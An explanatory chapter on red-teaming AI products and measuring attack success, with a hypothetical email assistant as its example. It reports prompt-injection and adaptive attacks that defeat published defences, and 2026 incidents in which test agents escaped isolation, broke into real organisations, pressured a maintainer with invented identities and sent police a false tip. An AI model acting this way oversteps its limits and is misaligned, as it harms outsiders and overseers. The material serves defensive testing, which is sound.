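Model developers need to test the bare model, because these tests are easy to repeat and the results are relevant to every product built on it. The email company's customers, however, use a system that can read and send their mail, so the company should test that system. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack on a model may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's filters, databases and other ordinary parts will probably miss vulnerabilities. In one operation, their testers combined several techniques to extract private user data from a product.

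The choice of target also affects which attacks to try. Much academic research concerns gradient-based attacks, which use a model's parameters to calculate the most effective input. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Microsoft's testers found that basic techniques often worked as well, and sometimes better. They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 100 web pages that seemed to have fooled a phishing detector and found that the attackers had relied on simple changes to the pages. A team that imitates ordinary criminals should try simple attacks first. If the product uses an open-weight model, the team should also plan gradient-based attacks, because anyone can download the model's parameters.

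### Deciding how much access to give

Testers who have only a customer's account show what an outsider could do in the same amount of time. But testers may have a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for years. A company can partly make up for this by giving testers information and privileges that attackers lack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had this kind of access when it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI could use models with some restrictions removed and unreleased versions of the safeguards. It could also read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for it. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately,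 and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI had strengthened them.

The drawback is that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for a real attacker to reach, so a report from such an exercise should record what access each finding required. The email company could give its testers the design documents and an unfiltered copy of the assistant, then have them repeat each successful attack from an ordinary account. The testers would then know which attacks a stranger could carry out now and which would work only if one protection failed.

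### Putting the team together

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, worked with OpenAI to look for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Access before the launch helped CAISI's team learn how the product's parts fitted together, and the team later attacked the released version. Its members had expertise in both conventional security and AI agent security, and they used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search.

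CAISI found two new conventional security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and this attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

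Conventional specialists working alone might have found both vulnerabilities and filed them as harmless, while AI specialists alone might have hijacked the agent without learning how much else they could reach through it. The case shows that a severity rating can be wrong when only one kind of specialist has made it, and the same risk applies to any agent with ordinary software around it. But this is a single success, reported by the company whose product was under attack, so it doesn't show how much more a mixed team finds on average.

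Some questions need experts from other fields. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting chemists or virologists about weapons and psychologists about harm to mental health. The email company would need someone who knows how email fraud works. Sinha and colleagues also want companies to limit testers' exposure to disturbing material and provide help afterwards.

### Rules of engagement for people and for AI agents

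The email company's rules for its testers could fit on one page. Testers may attack only invented mailboxes. They must send nothing to real addresses, leave the mail provider's servers alone, and stop and call a named person if they find a real customer's data. People fill the gaps in such rules from the law, their contracts and common sense, so nobody has to tell a professional tester not to deceive a stranger to get the job done.

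An AI agent under test can also act on the world, so the rules have to apply to it as well. In 2026 several organisations discovered that their agents had reached real outside systems. Most of the serious cases came from capability evaluations, in which the AI plays the attacker so that testers can measure its hacking skill. These evaluations are usually run with the product's safeguards switched off. A red team that attacks an agent runs a similar risk, because a hijacked agent can reach any system its tools and permissions allow.

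In late July, AISI was testing whether agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. The instructions didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's human maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI said that it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to do such things.

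Telling a model something false about its test environment can do more damage than telling it nothing. In tests built by Irregular, a security company, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and the models did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. In a different test, a newer model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic considers this encouraging but warns against concluding much from three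 uncontrolled cases.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment through previously unknown vulnerabilities and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the scope, but went ahead. Others refused to join in, so written rules would have restrained only some of the agents.

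Agents also overstepped in everyday work and in tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: running commands on someone else's server, submitting real forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to carry out example tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* explains that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

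A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps like this one. It is safer to list what the agent may do and block the rest by technical means. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules along these lines for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
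- Before the real test, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way through.
- The instructions say what is in scope and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), since a factual claim about the environment may turn out to be wrong.
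- An automated monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company dropped some public tests and moved others offline. OpenAI now isolates its test environments more strictly and monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations.

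These restrictions make tests less realistic. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent without the internet may appear less dangerous than it is. AISI is building finer controls that would let agents reach some parts of the internet, and it now requires a reason for granting any access. The choice is easier for the email company, because it can answer its question with a fake mail server and a few fake websites.

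### When to stop and whom to tell

A plan needs one rule for ending the exercise normally and another for stopping it in an emergency. Testers can't continue until they have found every vulnerability, as Karger and Schell recognised in the 1970s, and Microsoft's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. A fixed end date is easy to budget for, but it rewards slow testers and may cut off a promising attack. The email company could instead stop when the team has seriously tried to cause every forbidden outcome and then worked for, say, 100 hours without a new severe finding. This would give at least a rough idea of how hard the next one would be to find.

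An emergency stop depends on who has the authority to order it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. In late May, another team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company's new rule for the most severe alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the test running, since responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

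Findings should go first to the people who can fix the problems. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. This leaves the testers free to attack, but it works only if someone with authority over the launch also sees the findings. Suppliers need to hear about flaws in their products. After OpenAI's agents exploited another company's software, OpenAI told that company about one of the vulnerabilities on 6 July. Outsiders harmed by a test also need to be told, and the incidents of 2026 show that this can take a long time.

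| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the testers discovered it | When they told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic had still not reached one by 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a fourth organisation | January | August | By 9 September |
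| Agents in AISI's tests targeted outsiders | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | Week of 5 October |

In the cases with long delays, most of the delay came before the testers knew that anything had happened. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records in July but still missed the January break-in because it overlooked a set of transcripts. It found the case in August and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Hugging Face discovered its own break-in and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection.

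Live monitoring would therefore have shortened the delays more than a faster notification procedure would have. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate comes from a test on an incident the company already understood, so the monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Once testers learn of an incident, notifying the affected parties still matters. The Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day Anthropic published its October report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. A test plan should list a contact for each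 outside service the agent could reach and name the person who will notify them.

### Outside testers and the charge of "security theater"

Companies also use red teaming to reassure the public, which gives them a reason to prefer exercises that find little. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed industry cases and research. They found that exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed, and that the purpose was often vague. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but thought that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little.

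At the time, outsiders often had little evidence of red teaming beyond a company's statement that it had taken place. The 2025 exercises with AISI and CAISI address part of the criticism, because they had definite targets and testers from outside the company, and the findings led to repairs. Outsiders have since begun to investigate incidents too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety research group Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. In August 2026 Anthropic was assembling transcripts of its incidents to share with METR.

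Developers still control most of this access. The agreements with AISI and CAISI are voluntary, and much of the public evidence that they work comes from the companies and institutes that took part. The incidents have led developers to attach more conditions. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under its new rules. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. These precautions are reasonable, given what happened in AISI's and Irregular's tests. They also give a developer more say over how others examine its models, so an outside tester should publish the conditions it accepted along with its results.

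A reader of a plan or a report can often tell that an exercise had little chance of finding anything. The warning signs include:

- No possible result would have changed the launch or led to a repair.
- The testers had a different product from the one customers get, for example a chat window without the tools that can send mail.
- The rules excluded the likeliest attack, such as an email from a stranger.
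- The company's systems blocked the testers' accounts partway through, and nobody restored them.
- Testers tried each attack once, although the model's answers vary from run to run.
- The whole team had the same speciality.
- Testing began so late that the company had no time to fix anything before the launch.
- The report gives the number of testers and hours but doesn't describe what they tried.

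If none of these signs is present and the team still finds nothing, the company can check the team by planting a harmless flaw in the test copy of the assistant before the next exercise. The flaw could be a permission that lets the assistant read a second invented mailbox. Testers who miss it could easily have missed a real flaw like it. If they find it, the company learns only that they can find flaws of that kind.

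## Running attacks and measuring the result

Suppose the email company's testers send 1,000 hostile emails to invented mailboxes, and ten of them get the assistant to forward a bank statement. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, is 1 per cent. This rate depends not only on the assistant but also on how the testers defined the goal, how they graded the results, how often they tried and how skilled they were.

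### What the rate counts

In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections, which are planted in outside material such as emails. Participants could try an attack in a chat and see the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for grading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. It gives a success rate of 3.2 per cent, calculated by dividing successes by chats. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8 per cent, presumably because people submitted the attacks that already looked promising.

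Testers can also count the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. Only 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent. The email company needs the scenario results to learn which forbidden outcomes are possible. It can use the rate per attempt to estimate how much work an attacker would have to do.

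The measured success rate depends just as much on the attacker's goal. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its reply showed no sign of it. About 16 per cent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the action, and roughly half of those also hid it, so the official success rate was 8.5 per cent. A company that wants to prevent leaks of bank statements, whether or not customers notice them, should use the 16 per cent figure.

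A person or a program then has to decide which attempts succeeded. In the contest, a program checked the model's actions, while a language model scored its reply from 0 to 10 and passed anything above 7. Such graders make mistakes, and an attack can fool the grader instead of the target. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Grading errors distort the result most when the true success rate is low. If a grader wrongly marks 1 failed attack in 200 as a success, a model that resists every attack will have a measured attack success rate of 0.5 per cent, the same as Claude Opus 4.5.

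### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one of them to work. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The same formula applies to repeated requests to a language model. A success rate of 1 per cent per attempt gives the attacker a chance of about 63 per cent over 100 attempts. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance is about 10 per cent over 100 attempts and about 63 per cent over 1,000.

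Even if every attempt in a test fails, an attacker who can make many attempts may still have a good chance of success. Suppose 300 attempts all fail. The testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. This limit is the solution of (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, the rate at which 300 attempts would all fail 5 per cent of the time. (It is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.) But at a rate of 1 per cent, an attacker would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. To show with the same confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, the testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

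Low success rates also add up across customers. If a criminal sends one email to each of 10,000 customers and 0.5 per cent of such emails work, he can expect to get into about 50 mailboxes.

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p is constant, and neither assumption holds well in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark that allowed repeated attempts. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

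| Attempts | Measured success | Success predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so another 90 attempts on a hard scenario achieve little. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in 1 scenario in 100 and never in the rest. The average success rate is then 1 per cent, but even 100 attempts per scenario would break only that one.

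Correlation between attempts therefore makes the first formula overstate what an attacker gains from persistence. When a test has no successes, correlation instead makes the upper limit on the success rate look lower than it is. Suppose the 300 failed emails were ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

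A stronger attacker causes a more serious problem, because the measured success rate p describes only the people who took part in the test. In the 2025 contest, successes against several models began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have discovered an effective strategy and reused it. A team that stopped after 3,000 attempts would have measured a lower success rate against those models than participants later achieved.

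For the same reason, very narrow margins of error can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate against tool-using agents as 4.82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval calculated as if every attempt were independent would be about that wide, but a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A second contest with different people could easily produce a success rate outside the interval.

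### Attacks designed for a particular defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has redesigned for the particular defence it faces. Real attackers do this whenever the gain is worth the effort, but developers often test a new defence only against a published list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adaptively attacked 12 published defences. They used automated search, models trained to attack, and a contest with more than 500 participants. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had almost never succeeded.

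| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, which let through as little as 1% of a fixed set; 96–98% for RPO |
| Further training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for the first two; 96% for MetaSecAlign, up from 2% on a fixed set |
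| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The original near-zero figures may have been accurate for the attacks that the developers tried. But the developers were wrong to treat those attacks as representative of later ones, because attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the defence will stop a determined opponent.

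However, the figures for adaptive attacks don't predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their automated search could see how confident each filter was that it had detected an attack. They tested whether a defence could be beaten and deliberately set aside how hard it was to beat. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

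A measure of cost would help fill this gap. Karger and Schell recorded the hours and dollars they spent attacking Multics. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading AI models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The email company could compare a figure like this with what a stolen bank statement is worth to a thief.

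### What different attackers find and miss

Fixed test sets are easy to run and repeat. The email company can run the same 1,000 attacks before and after every update and see at once whether an old weakness has come back. But a fixed set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Many sets also include only one message per attack, whereas a real attacker who meets a refusal can try again in the same conversation.

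Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with attacks spread over a conversation, as SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes. Against GPT-5.4, single prompts succeeded in 2.7 per cent of cases and conversation attacks in 24.7 per cent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1 to 73.3 per cent, but for Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent, so a buyer can't estimate a model's conversation rate by multiplying its single-prompt rate by a constant. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its conversation rate from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that the model runs without reasoning by default.

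Human experts can study a product and find kinds of attack that aren't on any existing list. CAISI's testers did this when they combined two ordinary vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent with a prompt injection. A contest in which people type attacks into a text box would probably have missed that combination. But experts are expensive, and a small team has a limited number of ideas, so its success rate may depend more on who is on the team than on the product.

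Public contests bring in many more ideas. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4 per cent. Participants succeeded against every model. Indirect injections worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed straight into the chat. This is a particular risk for assistants that read strangers' emails, which can contain such injections.

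The published rates from this contest also need to be compared with care. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives rates of 1.5 to 6.7 per cent for individual models, but the paper's breakdown by type of attack has an overall average of 12.7 per cent. No weighted average of the models' rates could exceed 6.7 per cent, so the two sets of figures must be counted differently.

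The same contest shows how much skill matters. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt broke the models in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten attempts broke most models in nearly all scenarios. The contest's average success rate of 3.4 per cent greatly understates the danger from an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks.

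Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. After the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that uses a weaker model should therefore test it with attacks that have beaten the strongest ones. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had first broken, so one success doesn't establish that an attack is reliable.

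Difficult or tedious scenarios may get little attention in contests because participants focus on winning prizes. The late 2025 contest let attackers see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, an advantage most real attackers would not have. It also allowed only one planted message, so it could not measure attacks that build up over several exchanges.

Most people who enter red-teaming contests never break a model. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a contest that November, but only 1,179 of them broke any model. If three participants had been picked at random, there would have been about a 40 per cent chance that none of them had succeeded.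 Some participants may have barely tried, but a company that hires three testers without checking their record is taking a similar risk.

Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts overnight, but they tend to repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities, who ran two automated tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on both copies. The new attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 tasks on the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 on the other.

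Forty tasks is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools found a trick that worked and kept rewording it. The tools had checks to force variety, but these measured differences in wording, so a reworded version of the same attack could pass. A vendor that advertises thousands of successful attacks may therefore have found only a few weaknesses, and a report should group its successes by technique.

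### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI described the most ambitious automated attacker so far. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 products. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many things and the training procedure strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI used self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a round of training roughly as follows:

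1. The training program chooses a simulated task, such as answering a question from an inbox, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as extracting simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, watches what happens and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for these.
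5. The defender does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing all work.
6. The training program updates both models, and each faces a slightly better opponent in the next round.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much like the tools in the Waterloo experiment. OpenAI then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded it for finding each one's weaknesses.

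To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of the late 2025 contest and had it attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while the human contestants had succeeded in 13 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had found the reverse, with their human contestants collectively beating every scenario and automated search beating 69 per cent.

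The size of GPT-Red's lead is less certain. People attacked GPT-5.1 only in the second wave of the human contest and made fewer attempts on it than on the other models, while GPT-Red could concentrate on it. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation.

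GPT-Red also worked outside the simulations, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says it disclosed the vulnerabilities.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, and that only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded. In the rebuilt contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4 per cent. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the time on attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training. These cases were deliberately hard, and the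 results are a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05 per cent figure.

An outside test supports the same point. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0 per cent of the time, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Even if the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 1.5 per cent of the time, 30 times OpenAI's figure. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's covers attacks typed directly into a chat by an attacker that the model had trained against, while Gray Swan's covers instructions planted in outside material and counts a scenario as broken if any of the 15 attempts works. The email company should give more weight to Gray Swan's figure, because its main worry is an attack hidden in a stranger's email.

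### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Developers' own figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies used different benchmarks for prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, runs the same tests on many companies' models and publishes the results. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports.

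The attacks in the prompt injection benchmark draw on Gray Swan's contests. The benchmark's main figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises the model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at launch, with rates of 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models generally did worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3 per cent, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

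Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance in grading or sampling, and a company choosing a model for an email assistant should take them seriously. The gap between 2.3 and 2.5 per cent is too small to matter. These figures may not be comparable with the August result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tracker's change log refers to a version 2.0 of the benchmark.

The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the customer's own defences, and the customer's product may be more or less secure than the model inside it. The effect of added safeguards varied widely in Anthropic's tests. In a browser test of Claude Opus 5, they cut the attack success rate from 3.70 per cent to zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Space Lab. In an earlier test that allowed 200 attempts, they cut the rate only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, according to VentureBeat.

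Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also means outsiders can't inspect the scenarios. Some developers may also know the style of attack better than others, because Gray Swan gave companies in its late 2025 contest the attacks on their own models.

Gray Swan sells automated red teaming and software that blocks attacks, so alarming results could bring it customers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company trains these products on contest data and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a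 conflict-of-interest policy.

The launch results show no obvious favouritism. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, and Google's models finished ahead of OpenAI's. But bias could also affect which tests the company builds, and the rankings alone would not reveal that. The best check would be for an organisation without the same clients to repeat the tests.

### What to demand of a red team report

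Suppose the email company announces that its assistant blocked 99.7 per cent of 3,000 attacks. That result could come from a very safe product or a very weak test. A reader should ask for the details below, which the company could supply without revealing how any attack worked.

| What to ask | An adequate answer |
|---|---|
| What counted as success? | Mail from the inbox reached an address that the customer had not chosen |
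| What did the testers attack? | The product on sale on 1 November, with its normal settings and all filters on |
| Who attacked it, and for how long? | Two specialists in email fraud for 120 hours each, and one automated attacker |
| What did they know? | They had the filters' design documents and redesigned their attacks after the first week |
| What was an attempt, and how varied were the attempts? | One delivered email; 3,000 emails using 45 distinct techniques |
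| How many succeeded? | Nine emails, using three techniques, in 4 of 30 scenarios |
| Did the successes repeat? | The testers sent each of the nine 20 more times, and they worked between 3 and 18 times |
| Who graded the results? | A program checked outgoing mail, and a person reviewed all nine successes and 200 of the failures |
| Who paid, and who could block publication? | The company paid, and the testers could publish without its approval |

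These answers make 99.7 per cent much less reassuring. A stranger can get mail out in 4 of the 30 scenarios, and at least one of the emails works almost every time. If no attack had succeeded, the report should give the highest success rate consistent with that result, calculated from the 45 techniques because the 3,000 emails were not independent. That limit would be about 6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and it would apply only to attackers no better than the ones the company hired.

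## Scanning for threats that have not yet appeared

A red team can attack only today's product with today's tools. The email company also has to decide what to build next year, and some of the attacks that will matter then may not yet be possible or worth a criminal's effort. Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of such threats. Brundage and colleagues raised forecasting only as a question in 2018. Universities and governments have since run several exercises, and enough time has passed to check some of the results.

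### The procedure and how each step fails

The email company could run an exercise in seven steps.

1. **Fix the question and the time span.** "What will AI do to email?" has no usable answer. The company could ask which AI-assisted frauds against its customers will be cheap enough for ordinary criminals by the end of 2028. If the question is too wide, almost any later event will seem to confirm the answer.
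2. **Collect weak signals**, which are early and ambiguous signs of change, such as a laboratory demonstration, a fall in prices or an odd customer complaint. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest asking experts, studying past misuse of related technology, going through existing lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers and looking for weak points in high-risk systems. People who all read the same news will come back with last year's headlines.
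3. **Write scenarios** that state who does what to whom, and with what result. Writers tend to add vivid details, which make a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. If a story depends on five independent details, each with a 70 per cent chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.
4. **Rank the scenarios by harm and feasibility.** Averages can hide a sharp disagreement, and a group may underrate harms that none of its members would suffer.
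5. **Name observable indicators** that would show a threat coming closer. The company might choose a bank's report of a fraud in which an AI system conducted the whole correspondence. An indicator is useless if nobody measures it, or if it appears only after the damage.
6. **Assign an owner**, one person who watches the indicators and can spend money when they change. A committee will usually assume that somebody else is watching.
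7. **Revisit the scenarios on a fixed date** and record a verdict on each. Organisations often skip this step, or quietly reinterpret an old scenario to fit what happened.

### The University College London ranking of AI crimes

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on how criminals and terrorists might use AI over the next 15 years. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 from private companies. Most worked in Britain.

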